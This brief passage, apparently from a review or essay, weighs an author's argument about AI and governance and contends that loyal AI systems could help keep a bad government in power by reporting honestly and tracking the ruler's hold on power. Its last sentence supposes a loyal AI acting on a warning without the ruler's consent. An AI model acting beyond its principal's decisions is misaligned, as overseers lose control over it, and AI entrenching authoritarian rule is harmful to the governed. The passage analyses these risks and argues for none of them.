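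His argument is strongest against the claim that AI could run a government well, and weaker against the fear that it could keep a bad government in power. AI systems loyal to a ruler would have no careers to protect, so they would have less reason than officials to falsify reports. The ruler could also settle conflicts between goals by ignoring most of the goals. He could check every day whether he was still in charge, which is much easier to measure than whether a society is flourishing. He might still ignore a warning he didn't want to hear, as East Germany's leaders did, but a loyal AI system might be able to act on it without him.
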